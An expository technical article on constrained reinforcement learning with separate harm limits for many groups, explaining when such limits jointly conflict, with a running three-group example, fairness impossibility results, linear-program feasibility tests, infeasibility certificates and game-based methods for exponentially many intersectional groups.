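# When harm limits for many groups cannot all be met: detecting the conflict and deciding which limits to loosen

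## Harm limits for groups and what it means for them to conflict

Constrained learning methods train a system to do well on one measure while keeping others within fixed bounds. The main measure is the reward, a number that represents success at the task. The bounds may limit energy use, crashes, or harm to people. When one system serves several groups, its developers can set a separate harm limit for each group, which is the highest expected harm the system may cause that group. Separate limits matter because an average doesn't show how harm is distributed among the groups. For example, a system that harms one user in a thousand can look safe even if nearly all of those users belong to the same small group.

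Limits can also conflict, even when developers can meet each one on its own. If no way of running the system meets all of them at once, the set of limits is jointly infeasible. Longer or better training does not help, because there is no solution to find.

### The constrained problem

The usual model of a system that acts step by step is the Markov decision process. At each step the system is in some state and takes an action. The action earns a reward and leads to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy, written π, is the rule for choosing actions: it gives every available action a probability in every state, so it may randomise. A constrained Markov decision process adds costs that have to stay below thresholds. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*,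 define it with m costs and m thresholds. If the i-th cost is the harm to group i, the problem reads:

maximise R(π) over all policies π, subject to C_i(π) ≤ b_i for i = 1, …, m.

Here R(π) is the expected total reward and b_i is the harm limit for group i. The expected harm C_i(π) adds up the harm c_i(s_t, a_t) that each action a_t does to group i in state s_t, and averages the sum over chance:

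C_i(π) = E_π[ Σ_t c_i(s_t, a_t) ].

In *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces*, Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2025) study a closely related problem, where each group's reward must stay above a minimum, instead of its harm staying below a maximum. They also note that if d attributes such as race, gender and income each divide a population in two, there are 2^d intersectional groups. Ten attributes give 1,024 groups.

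A harm limit states the wanted outcome directly and leaves training to find how heavily to weigh the harm against the reward. One could instead subtract each harm from the reward with a fixed weight and train on the total, but nobody knows beforehand which weight yields which level of harm. In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) trained simulated robots with the aim of keeping average motor torque below 25 percent. With the same fixed weight of 0.1, one robot ended at 13.6 percent and another at 32.8 percent.

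### A running example

Suppose that a company publishes one stream of answers, and that three groups, A, B and C, all read it. Every answer has a style that suits one of the groups. An answer does no harm to the group whose style it uses, and it harms each of the others with a probability of 10 percent. If a share x_i of the answers has the style that suits group i, the three shares sum to 1, and the percentage of answers that harm group i is

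C_i = 10(1 − x_i).

The limit for each group is 6 percent. An answer in A's style earns a reward of 10, one in B's style 8 and one in C's style 5, so the reward is 10x_A + 8x_B + 5x_C. The policy is the choice of the shares x_A, x_B and x_C. This is a constrained Markov decision process with one state and one step, which keeps the arithmetic short without leaving out anything that matters for the conflict.

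The limit 10(1 − x_i) ≤ 6 holds exactly when x_i ≥ 0.4. The table gives the policy with the highest reward for each combination of limits.

| Limits in force | Best shares (A, B, C) | Reward | Harm to A, B, C (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none, or A only | 1, 0, 0 | 10 | 0, 10, 10 |
| B only | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 9.2 | 4, 6, 10 |
| C only | 0.6, 0, 0.4 | 8 | 4, 10, 6 |
| A and B | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 9.2 | 4, 6, 10 |
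| A and C | 0.6, 0, 0.4 | 8 | 4, 10, 6 |
| B and C | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 7.2 | 8, 6, 6 |
| A, B and C | no policy | – | – |

Any one or two of the limits are easy to meet, but meeting all three would take 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.2 times the whole stream. If two limits are met, at most 0.2 of the stream is left for the third group, whose harm is then at least 8 percent.

### The Lagrangian and its multipliers

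Algorithms rarely work on the constrained problem as it stands. They fold the limits into a single expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − Σ_i λ_i (C_i(π) − b_i), with every λ_i ≥ 0.

The multiplier λ_i is the weight that training puts on group i's harm. Training alternates between improving the policy for the current multipliers and adjusting the multipliers for the current policy. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual scheme, in which a multiplier tends to rise while its limit is broken and to fall while the limit is met. If the limits cannot all be met at once, nothing stops the rise, a problem that a later section covers.

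In the running example with only the limits for A and B in force, setting λ_A = 0 and λ_B = 0.2 makes the Lagrangian 10x_A + 10x_B + 5x_C − 0.8. Answers in A's style and in B's style are now worth the same, and the highest value is 9.2, which is also the best reward in the table. If λ_B were slightly lower, the whole stream would go to A's style, and if it were slightly higher, to B's, so the mix of 0.6 and 0.4 is among the best choices only when λ_B is exactly 0.2. This multiplier is also the rate at which the reward rises as B's limit is loosened. Raising that limit from 6 to 7 percent would free a tenth of the stream for A's style and add 0.2 to the reward.

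The two values of 9.2 match because of a general theorem. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved that maximising the Lagrangian over policies, then minimising the result over multipliers, gives the best reward under the constraints. The theorem requires bounded rewards and Slater's condition, meaning that some policy stays strictly below every limit. The main justification for training with multipliers therefore assumes that the limits do not conflict.

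### Conflict as a picture

Every policy produces a list of expected harms, one number per group, and this list is a point in a space with m dimensions. The points that policies can reach form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. The reason is randomisation. Take two policies π₁ and π₂, toss a coin that lands heads with probability p, and follow π₁ for the whole run after heads and π₂ after tails. The expected harm to each group is then

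p C_i(π₁) + (1 − p) C_i(π₂),

with the same p for every group. As p goes from 0 to 1, the point travels along the line from one policy's harms to the other's. The coin toss at the start is not essential. Paternain and colleagues work with the share of time, weighted towards the near future, that a policy spends on each combination of state and action. Expected harm is linear in these shares, the possible shares themselves form a convex set, and so some ordinary policy that randomises step by step has the same expected harms as the mixture.

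Without randomisation, the set of achievable points can have gaps. *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* (Main and Randour, 2025) describes a commuter who can cycle or wait for a train during a strike. The commuter wants to arrive on time with a probability above 90 percent and to travel for less than 27 time units on average. No fixed plan achieves both, but the commuter can do so by choosing at random between always waiting for the train and trying the train twice before cycling. Main and Randour also prove that, when all expected payoffs are finite, mixing at most d + 1 fixed plans is enough to reach any achievable point in d dimensions. In the running example, likewise, a stream in one style throughout leaves two groups at 10 percent harm, so meeting even two limits requires a mixture of styles.

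For a finite model, the set has flat faces and finitely many corners. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves this for several reward functions that share one set of transition probabilities, a setting that also covers several kinds of harm. The set can still be hard to handle because the number of corners and faces can grow exponentially with the number of states, according to *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking for Real-Time Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2026).

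The permitted region is the set of points whose i-th coordinate is at most b_i for every i. The limits conflict when this region and the reachable set have no point in common. In the running example, the reachable set is a triangle with corners (0, 10, 10), (10, 0, 10) and (10, 10, 0). Since the shares sum to 1, the three harms sum to 20 under every policy, but harms within their limits sum to at most 18, so no point of the triangle is in the permitted region. An infeasibility certificate generalizes this kind of argument from a weighted sum of harms. In *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints*, Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues (2019) give an algorithm that looks for the mixed policy whose point is nearest to the permitted region. The smallest distance is zero if all the limits can be met, and it is about 1.15 percentage points in this example.

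These limits apply to expected harm, which can hide how much harm groups actually face. If the company picked one of the three styles at random, with equal odds, and published the entire stream in that style, the expected harms would match those of a balanced mixture, but two groups would face 10 percent. Choosing the style at random for each answer avoids this. Eaton and colleagues warn of the same problem in their own method, where a mixture of policies can meet a constraint on average even though single policies in it may violate the constraint badly. Their remedy counts only the violations, so slack under one policy cannot offset a violation under another. This requirement is stricter, and a set of limits that can be met on average may fail it.

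### Comfortably feasible, barely feasible, jointly infeasible

A single number tells how much room the limits leave. The common margin is the largest amount by which one policy can stay under every limit at once:

ρ = max_π min_i (b_i − C_i(π)).

Stradi and colleagues define ρ as the most room under its limit that any policy can guarantee to every group. They define it for problems that meet Slater's condition, where ρ is positive, but the same formula makes sense when ρ is zero or negative. In the running example, the room for group i is 6 − 10(1 − x_i) = 10x_i − 4. Equal shares of one third are the best choice, and they leave every group at 6.67 percent harm, so ρ = −0.67 percentage points. With only two limits in force, giving each of those two groups half the stream yields ρ = 1.

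Limits are comfortably feasible when ρ is well above zero. If the company's limit were 8 percent for every group, each would need a share of only 0.2, the remaining 0.4 could go wherever the reward is highest, and ρ would be 1.33. At a limit of exactly 6.67 percent, ρ is zero. Only the policy with equal shares meets all the limits, and Slater's condition fails. At any lower limit, ρ is negative and the limits are jointly infeasible. Paternain and colleagues then give the constrained problem a value of minus infinity to indicate that there is no best policy.

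Barely feasible limits, with ρ at or just above zero, are worth distinguishing from comfortably feasible ones because learning gets harder as the margin shrinks. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) treats the margin as a measure of both the size of the feasible region and the difficulty of the problem. Real systems also estimate harms from data, and when the margin is smaller than the estimation error, developers may mistake feasible limits for infeasible ones, or the reverse.

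A trained policy that breaks a limit is weak evidence that the limits conflict. In *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain that a controller can fail to satisfy its constraints either because the policy was imperfectly trained or because the constraints were poorly designed. They study physical safety at every moment, as in emergency braking, but the same distinction applies to harm limits for groups. Much of the theory of training does not make this distinction because it assumes that the constraints can be met. For example, the convergence proof of Tessler and colleagues requires every local minimum of the expected cost to satisfy the constraint.

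### A current case: a welfare floor for a protected group

The constrained problem now has a version for language models. Developers commonly tune these models by reinforcement learning from human feedback: people compare pairs of answers, a statistical model infers a reward from their choices, and training steers the language model towards answers with a high reward. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, suppose that two populations judge the same pairs, a target population and a protected group. From a fixed batch of such comparisons they estimate a reward for each population, r₁ and r₂. The problem is then to maximise the expected value of r₁, less a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, subject to

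E_π[r₂] ≥ J_min.

J_min is the lowest acceptable welfare for the protected group. Reversing the signs turns it into a harm limit. Here the prompt replaces the state, and the complete answer replaces the action.

They guarantee, with a probability that the developer fixes in advance, that the protected group's expected welfare falls short of the floor by at most the error bound ε₂ on the group's estimated reward plus an optimisation error. More computing reduces only the optimisation error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/T after T updates of the multiplier. Reducing ε₂ takes more or better comparisons, and the bound shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of their number. The basic algorithm may therefore leave the group slightly below its floor. A conservative variant raises the floor by ε₂ before solving the problem, and the policy it returns meets the original floor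 with the same probability.

Both results assume that the floor is feasible, specifically that some policy gives the protected group strictly more than J_min (Slater's condition). To check this, Latham and Moharrami take the answer with the highest estimated reward for the protected group on every prompt, average these rewards, and subtract the floor and the error bound for that policy. A positive remainder certifies that the floor can be met. The conservative variant makes a similar check against its raised floor and stops without returning a policy if the check fails, but this does not prove that the original floor is impossible to meet. A true margin above 2ε₂ is enough to pass, but a smaller one may go undetected.

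The assumption is much stronger with several protected groups, because a single policy has to meet all the limits at once. Checking each group separately can miss a conflict. In the running example, the policy that is best for A beats A's limit by 6 percentage points, and the same is true for B and C under their own best policies. Three separate checks would therefore approve three limits that no single policy can meet together.

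The guarantee has other limitations, which Latham and Moharrami state. It covers only the average over a fixed distribution of prompts, so it does not apply to a particular prompt or answer, or after the prompts change. It assumes that the rewards are linear in known features of the prompt and answer. The floor also needs a calibrated scale, because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. Adding a constant to all of r₂ would leave every recorded preference unchanged but could change whether the group is above J_min.

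Latham and Moharrami's main experiment is not a hard test of the feasibility assumption. It uses about 74,000 training comparisons labeled for safety and helpfulness, which are two criteria of quality rather than the preferences of two populations. The objective is to maximize safety while keeping helpfulness above a floor. They set that floor 70 percent of the way from the reference policy's helpfulness score to the best score that the candidate answers allowed, which guaranteed, before the algorithm ran, that the floor could be met on the training data with a margin of about 0.10. The estimated shortfall fell from 0.2394 under the reference policy to 0.0006 on the training data and to zero on the test data.

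## How limits that each work alone come into conflict

### Shared decisions

The limits in the running example conflict because A, B and C all read the same stream. If the company gave each group its own stream, it could write every answer in its readers' style and do no harm at all. More generally, suppose that the policy can tell the groups apart and that its choices for one group do not affect the others. The policy then consists of separate parts π_1, …, π_m, the harm to group i depends only on π_i, and the common margin simplifies to

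ρ = min_i max_{π_i} (b_i − C_i(π_i)).

This is zero or more exactly when each limit can be met alone, so checking the limits one by one is enough. With three streams, the margin would be 6 percentage points instead of −0.67.

Each limit must also refer to only one group. *Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trains a separate policy for each group but caps the difference between any two groups' expected returns. Under this cap, whether group A's return is acceptable depends on group B's, so the policies cannot be chosen independently.

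A shared budget has the same effect as a shared output. Eaton and colleagues give the examples of disaster relief for several neighbourhoods, and of hospital beds and ventilators. In the running example, suppose each group has its own stream of answers, all of equal length. An answer has a 10 percent chance of doing harm unless a reviewer checks it first, and the company has enough reviewers for one stream. If group i gets a share x_i of the reviewing, its harm is again 10(1 − x_i) percent. Meeting three limits of 6 percent would again take 1.2 times the reviewing the company can do, even though it can tell the groups apart perfectly.

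Limits can also conflict because groups share a model with limited capacity. *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* (Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which one feature predicts success perfectly in two groups, but in opposite directions. A linear classifier adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. It has a single weight for this feature, so it cannot be right more than half the time in both groups, even if group membership is one of its inputs. If half of each group succeeds, one linear classifier can have an error rate of 0 percent in the first group and 50 percent in the second, and another can do the reverse. Choosing between them by coin toss gives each group an expected error rate of 25 percent, and no mixture does better for both. A linear classifier can therefore meet an error limit of 20 percent for either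 group alone, but even randomising cannot meet it for both.

Dwork and colleagues define the cost of coupling as the largest gap, over all possible data, between the loss of the best single classifier for all groups and the loss of the best set of separate classifiers, one per group. They prove that it is at least 1/4 for linear classifiers and for decision trees of bounded size. If the gap is φ for some population, any shared classifier gives at least one group at least φ more loss than that group's own best classifier would. The limits therefore conflict if each is less than φ above the lowest loss possible for its group. Separate classifiers remove the conflict, but some jurisdictions prohibit classifying groups differently for tasks such as hiring.

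A richer model can sometimes do the same. In *Multi-group Learning for Hierarchical Groups*, Deng and Hsu (2024) consider groups whose best simple classifiers differ so much that no simple classifier suits them all. When any two groups are either nested or disjoint, their algorithm builds a decision tree that applies different classifiers to different parts of the population. With enough data, the tree performs nearly as well on each group as that group's best simple classifier.

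Developers often train one language model on many languages, which provides evidence on a larger scale. In *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026), which covers the correction of informal spelling, performance fell by about 40 percent when one model of fixed size served 12 languages, and more data did not prevent the decline. *ATLAS* (2025) estimates a milder effect, partly offset because training on one language helps with others. In *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026), a study of models that read text as images, a larger model recovered the losses. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the space in which a model represents text needs to grow only logarithmically with the number of languages. When limited capacity causes the conflict, developers can try a larger model before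 they loosen any limit, but no increase in size would help a company whose groups all read one stream.

### The number of groups

Suppose that m groups read the company's stream, each with a style that suits it alone. The shares still sum to 1, so some group gets at most 1/m of the stream. Equal shares are the best that the company can do for the worst-off group, and the lowest limit that all m groups can share is

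10(1 − 1/m) percent.

That is 5 percent for two groups, 6.67 for three, 7.5 for four and 9 for ten. A group that the company ignores faces 10 percent, so a common limit for ten groups can be only one percentage point lower than that.

The same constraint applies when the limits are unequal. The harms sum to 10(m − 1) under every policy, so limits of at most 10 percent each can all be met exactly when they sum to at least 10(m − 1). If one of ten groups had a limit of 6 percent, the other nine limits would have to average at least 9.33 percent.

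Adding a limit can never raise the common margin, because the minimum is then taken over more groups, but it may leave the margin unchanged. If A's style also suited a fourth group, D, so that the harm to D always equaled the harm to A, giving D the same limit would not change the margin. The conflict grows only when the added groups need something different from the shared decision. Even then, a good compromise can keep it from growing further. For example, a style that harmed every group with a probability of 5 percent would satisfy a limit of 6 percent for any number of groups.

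### Overlapping groups

The number of groups rises fastest when people belong to several at once. Splitting people by d yes-or-no attributes gives 2^d cells, the smallest groups, such as older women with low incomes. Coarser groups, such as women or older women, add many more. Ten attributes produce 59,048 groups, including 1,024 cells, by the formula in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018).

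For limits on a harm rate, only the cells matter. Any coarser group G is a union of cells that do not overlap. If w_k is the share of G's members who are in cell k, the harm rate in G is

C_G = Σ_k w_k C_k, with Σ_k w_k = 1.

The rate in G is a weighted average of the rates in its cells, so if every cell's rate is at most b, the rate in G is too. A policy that keeps all 1,024 cells within a limit therefore keeps all 59,048 groups within it, and adding the same limit for the coarser groups cannot create a conflict.

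Foulds and colleagues prove the equivalent result for their own measure, which compares groups by the ratio of their outcome probabilities. They illustrate it with admissions figures adapted from data on kidney stone treatments. Applicants of gender A have rejection rates of 7 and 27 percent in two racial groups, against 13 and 31 percent for gender B. Gender A is rejected less often in both racial groups but more often overall, at 22 percent against 17, because most of its applicants belong to the racial group with higher rejection rates. Averaging can reverse a comparison between groups (Simpson's paradox), but it cannot raise either gender's overall rate above 31 percent, the highest rate for any combination of gender and race.

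The argument does not hold when harm is a total. Eaton and colleagues define a group's reward as a sum over all visited states that belong to the group. If harm is summed this way, two cells with six harmed people each combine into a group with twelve, so a coarser group would need a higher limit.

The argument also fails in reverse, because limits can hold for broad groups but not for the smaller groups where they overlap. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a population split evenly by race and by gender, and a classifier that gives a positive label only to black men and white women. Men, women, black people and white people each receive positive labels at a rate of 50 percent, but the rate is 100 percent for black men and white women and 0 percent for black women and white men. If the label were harmful, a limit of 60 percent would hold for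 all four broad groups, while black men and white women would each exceed it by 40 percentage points.

That example shows a classifier breaking limits in the cells, not that the limits are infeasible. But feasibility can differ too. Let age and gender divide the company's readers into four cells, each with its own style. Young men and old women make up 45 percent of readers each, and young women and old men 5 percent each. If the company splits the stream evenly between the styles of the two large cells, these face 5 percent harm and the two small cells face 10. Men, women, the young and the old each have nine tenths of their members in a large cell, so each of these groups faces

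0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 10 = 5.5 percent.

All four therefore meet the limit of 6 percent, but the four cells cannot all meet a limit below 7.5 percent. Someone who checked age and gender only separately would miss the conflict, and the smallest groups would bear the harm.

Finer groups are not always better. Kearns and colleagues note that any imperfect classifier looks unfair to the group it misclassifies, so no useful classifier could satisfy every conceivable group. They consider only groups defined by simple rules on protected attributes. They also multiply each group's deviation from the average by its share of the population, because estimates for tiny groups are unreliable. Foulds and colleagues object that this gives less weight to minorities. A group with 5 percent of the population may deviate by up to twenty times the weighted limit. The weighting makes the limits easier to meet together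 partly because it loosens them for the smallest groups.

### Several kinds of error

One limit per group may not be enough, because a policy that meets a limit on one measure can still break a limit on another. In a simulated swimming task, Song and colleagues trained an existing algorithm to keep the gap between two groups small when the goal was to reach the far end. The resulting policy far exceeded the permitted gap on a closely related goal, passing a point partway along.

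A classifier's false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that it flags, and its false negative rate is the share of actual positives that it misses. The averaging argument works for either rate alone but not for a combination of the two, because a group's negatives and positives may be spread differently over its cells.

Blum and Lykouris (2019), in *Advancing subgroup fairness via sleeping experts*, show how a conflict can result. Two groups, here called P and N, have a fifth of their members in common. Outside the overlap, everyone in P is positive and everyone in N is negative. Inside it, positives and negatives are equally common and impossible to tell apart. Each group wants a low average of its two error rates. Labelling the whole overlap negative gives P an average of 1/18, and labelling it positive does the same for N. But the people in the overlap can get only one label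 each. If the classifier labels them positive with probability p, the averages are

(1 + 8p)/18 for P and (9 − 8p)/18 for N.

At best, both groups get 5/18, or about 28 percent, five times what each could have had alone. This happens because the same mistake counts differently in the two groups. All of P's negatives are in the overlap, so a false positive there raises P's false positive rate far more than N's. If both groups counted errors equally, any labelling of the overlap would give each an error rate of 10 percent, so they would not conflict over how to label it.

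Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, ask more generally which measures of loss let one predictor serve all overlapping groups. A loss that averages over a group's members always does, because the best prediction for each person is then also the best for every group to which that person belongs. Limits on plain error rates that can each be met alone can therefore all be met together, provided the predictor can choose separately for every combination of features.

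The best-known impossibility results concern equality between groups. They arose from a dispute over COMPAS, a score that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows why both could be right. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends (its base rate), PPV the share of flagged people who reoffend, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates. Then

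FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

If PPV and FNR are the same in two groups but p differs, FPR must differ as well. In the data that Chouldechova used, 51 percent of black and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended. Suppose, for illustration, that PPV is 60 percent and FNR 40 percent in both groups:

| Per 1,000 defendants | Reoffend | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Do not reoffend | False positive rate |
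|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 510 | 306 | 204 | 490 | 41.6% |
| White | 390 | 234 | 156 | 610 | 25.6% |

To lower the rate for black defendants to 25.6 percent at the same PPV, the classifier would have to miss 63 percent of those who reoffend instead of 40 percent.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores that estimate probabilities. They require calibration in each group, meaning that of the people with a score of 0.7, for instance, 70 percent reoffend. They also require that reoffenders have the same average score y in both groups, and that the others have the same average score x. Calibration makes the average score in a group equal to its base rate, so that

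(1 − p)x + py = p.

Each base rate gives a different line in x and y, and the two lines cross only at x = 0 and y = 1, where prediction is perfect. All three conditions can therefore hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that the conditions can hold approximately only if one of these two cases holds approximately.

Harm limits, by contrast, cap errors without requiring groups to have equal rates. In the table, both groups would meet a cap of 45 percent on each of the false positive rate, the false negative rate and the share of flags that are wrong, even though their false positive rates differ. Unequal base rates alone do not make such caps impossible to meet. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) notes that a perfect classifier has a false positive rate of zero whatever the base rates are. It also has no false negatives,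 so it meets every cap.

Caps on error rates conflict only when prediction is imperfect, and they can conflict even within a single group. A classifier without useful information that flags a share q of people at random has a false positive rate of q and a false negative rate of 1 − q. If both rates are capped at 40 percent, it can meet the false positive cap by flagging nobody or the false negative cap by flagging everybody, but not both, because the two rates sum to 100 percent. Features that predict the outcome better can lower both rates at once, making it possible to meet both caps.

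## Testing whether all the limits can be met at once

Since limits that work one at a time can still clash, developers have to look for a single policy that meets them all. Whether such a policy exists has nothing to do with the reward. The test therefore leaves the reward out and looks for the policy whose worst breach of any limit is smallest:

z* = min_π max_i (C_i(π) − b_i).

Group i's excess is C_i(π) − b_i, which is negative when the policy π stays under the group's limit. If z* is zero or less, the policy that attains it meets every limit; otherwise, every policy breaks at least one. The common margin ρ equals −z*.

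In the running example, where the common margin is −0.67 percentage points, z* is 0.67 points, and equal shares attain it.

This problem always has a solution, even when the limits conflict and the constrained problem has none, because every policy has some worst excess. The limits can be in different units, such as injuries and money, because rescaling them changes the size of z* but not its sign.

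### A linear program for known problems

If the problem is finite and its transition probabilities are known, a standard solver can compute z*. The method replaces the policy with its occupancy measure, which is the share of time that the policy spends on each combination of state and action. Grontas, Tsiamis and Lygeros (2024), in *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, define it as

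q(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a).

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight, and the factor 1 − γ makes the shares sum to 1. Not every list of shares is possible, because the system can be in a state only if it started there or moved there. With μ(s) as the probability of starting in state s, this requirement reads

Σ_a q(s, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} P(s | s′, a′) q(s′, a′) for every state s.

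Any non-negative shares that satisfy these equations belong to some policy. To recover it, one divides q(s, a) by the total share of state s, which gives the probability of taking action a there. Expected harm is a plain weighted sum of the shares, so the whole test is a linear program:

minimise z subject to Σ_{s,a} c_i(s, a) q(s, a) − b_i ≤ z for every group i, the equations above, and q ≥ 0.

Harm is now a discounted average per step, so the limits have to be on the same scale. The running example has one state, q consists of the three shares x_A, x_B and x_C, and the equations only require them to sum to 1.

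The program has one variable for each state-action pair, plus z. Grontas and colleagues timed solvers on random problems with 5,000 states, 10 actions and 10 linear constraints. These problems also had an objective, but a feasibility test of the same size has nearly the same form. The commercial solver Gurobi took 72 seconds when each action could lead to 5 percent of the states and 757 seconds when it could lead to half of them. Their algorithm took 11 to 12 seconds in both cases, but its objective values were slightly worse.

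That algorithm alternates between improving the policy and moving the shares to the nearest point that satisfies the constraints. It reports infeasibility when the shares have almost stopped changing but still break a constraint by more than a set tolerance. In one example, an agent had to cross a grid of 625 cells with 45 obstacles. It could reach its destination when the permitted discounted collision probability was 0.0002, but not when it was 0.00002. A finding of infeasibility from this algorithm depends on numerical tolerances, which is one reason to want a proof that others can check.

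### The infeasibility certificate

Nobody can check every policy one by one, but a suitable weighting of the groups can rule them all out together. Give each group a weight w_i of zero or more, with the weights summing to 1. For a fixed policy, the weighted average of the excesses is largest when all the weight is on the group with the worst excess. This means that

z* = min_π max_w Σ_i w_i (C_i(π) − b_i).

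The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, allows the minimum and the maximum to trade places. It requires both sets of choices to be convex and compact, meaning closed and bounded, and the expression to be linear in each choice. The weights satisfy this, and so do the harms that randomised policies can reach. Hence

z* = max_w min_π Σ_i w_i (C_i(π) − b_i).

If z* is positive, the best weights therefore give every policy a weighted excess of at least z*. In other words,

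Σ_i w_i C_i(π) > Σ_i w_i b_i for every policy π.

Weights with this property are an infeasibility certificate. If such weights exist, the limits conflict, because a policy that met all the limits would have no positive excess, so no weighted average of its excesses could be positive. This argument does not use the theorem. The theorem adds the converse, that a certificate exists whenever the limits conflict.

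In the running example, equal weights are a certificate that the limits conflict, because the average harm is 6.67 percent under every mix and the average limit is 6 percent. Unequal weights can also work. For any weights, the weighted harm is lowest when the whole stream goes to the group with the largest weight, and it then equals 10(1 − max_i w_i). This exceeds 6 whenever every weight is below 0.4. For example, weights of 0.38, 0.31 and 0.31 give 6.2, which is enough to prove the conflict, but weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 give only 5, which is not.

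Every weighting gives a lower bound on z*, and every policy gives an upper bound. With weights of 0.38, 0.31 and 0.31, the lower bound is 0.2 points. Shares of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 have a worst excess of 1 point, so the upper bound is 1 point. Developers can stop as soon as both bounds are on the same side of zero.

Most linear programming solvers produce the best weights along with the solution. Grontas and colleagues prove a similar result for their algorithm. When no policy meets the constraints, its steps converge to a direction that defines a plane separating all achievable shares from all permitted shares. The weights also give a first hint of which limits clash, which a later section covers.

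Checking a certificate requires finding the policy with the lowest total weighted harm. Ordinary reinforcement learning can search for this policy, but training a neural network doesn't prove that the policy it produces is the best one, and another might do better. Exact methods such as dynamic programming can prove this for small, known problems. Showing that all the limits can be met is easier, because one policy that meets them is enough.

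### A separate training run for unknown problems

When the transition probabilities are unknown or the states too numerous to list, developers can run the test by training policies. Miryoosefi and colleagues set this up as a game between two algorithms. One adjusts the weights, shifting them towards the limits that recent policies have broken. The other can be any standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and its only reward is the negative of the weighted excess. The final policy picks at random among all the policies from the run.

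If all the limits can be met at once, then for any weights some policy has a weighted excess of zero or less. In each round, the reinforcement learning algorithm only has to find such a policy, which is less work than finding the best one. The developers can also keep the earlier policies and first check whether one of them meets this condition under the new weights. If no possible policy meets it, the current weights are a certificate that the limits cannot all be met.

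In practice, a run can fail to find a policy that meets every limit, but it cannot prove that none exists. Miryoosefi and colleagues stop when training has gone on too long without success and call the problem "empirically infeasible", which they distinguish from actual infeasibility, where no policy could succeed. Even on a feasible problem, the final policy may miss the limits slightly. Part of its distance from the permitted region shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds. The rest comes from errors in training and in measuring harm, and more rounds do not reduce it.

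The method was tested on a small grid where a simulated rover had to reach a goal without hitting rocks. The limits were a crash probability of at most 0.2 and a reward of at least −0.17. The method met both after about 8,000 steps in the environment. Tessler and colleagues' algorithm had already earned slightly more than the required reward under the same crash limit, so the two limits were compatible. The experiment therefore does not show how reliably the method detects a conflict.

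### Exponentially many groups

Both methods keep a separate weight or inequality for every group. With 30 yes-or-no attributes there are more than a billion intersectional groups, too many to list. Eaton and colleagues avoid listing them by searching in each round for the group that the current policy treats worst.

In their model, a function g(s) equals 1 if state s belongs to group g and 0 otherwise, and each step's reward goes to every group to which the current state belongs. The expected total for group g over H steps, V_g(π), has to reach a floor α. A learner chooses policies and a regulator chooses weights λ_g, both of them algorithms. In the simplest version, the regulator puts a fixed total weight on the group furthest below its floor, or no weight at all if every group has reached it. The learner then maximises the adjusted reward

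r(s, a) + Σ_g λ_g (r(s, a) g(s) − α/H),

which counts the reward to the chosen group more heavily. The result is the average of all the policies and weights from the run. At most one new group receives weight per round, so even with a billion groups the sum stays short.

The method relies on two subroutines, called oracles. The learner's oracle must find a nearly optimal policy for a single reward, which is standard reinforcement learning. The regulator's oracle receives a number for each state, or for each state visited so far, and must find the group whose states have the lowest sum. The policy is fixed during this search, so the regulator's oracle doesn't have to solve a control problem. Both oracles can give approximate answers, but the guarantees assume that the search over groups is fast, which Eaton and colleagues name as a limitation.

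How quickly the game reaches a near-optimal solution depends on the setting:

| Setting | How the regulator chooses | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Few enough states to list | Adds random noise to past rewards, then picks the worst-off group | Rounds polynomial in the number of states and in the logarithm of the number of groups |
| Many states, groups with a small separator set | Does the same, but adds noise only on the separator set | Rounds polynomial in the size of that set and in the logarithm of the number of groups |
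| Many states, any groups | Picks the worst-off group under the average of past policies | Convergence in the limit, with no polynomial bound |

A separator set is a set of states such that, for any two different groups, at least one state in the set belongs to one group but not the other. If each group consists of the people who have certain attributes from a list of d, then d states are enough, one for each attribute, lacking only that attribute. This works because a group requires an attribute exactly when it excludes the state that lacks it. The second guarantee therefore covers intersectional groups. The polynomial can still be large. With listed states, the stated number of rounds grows with the sixth power of the number of states.

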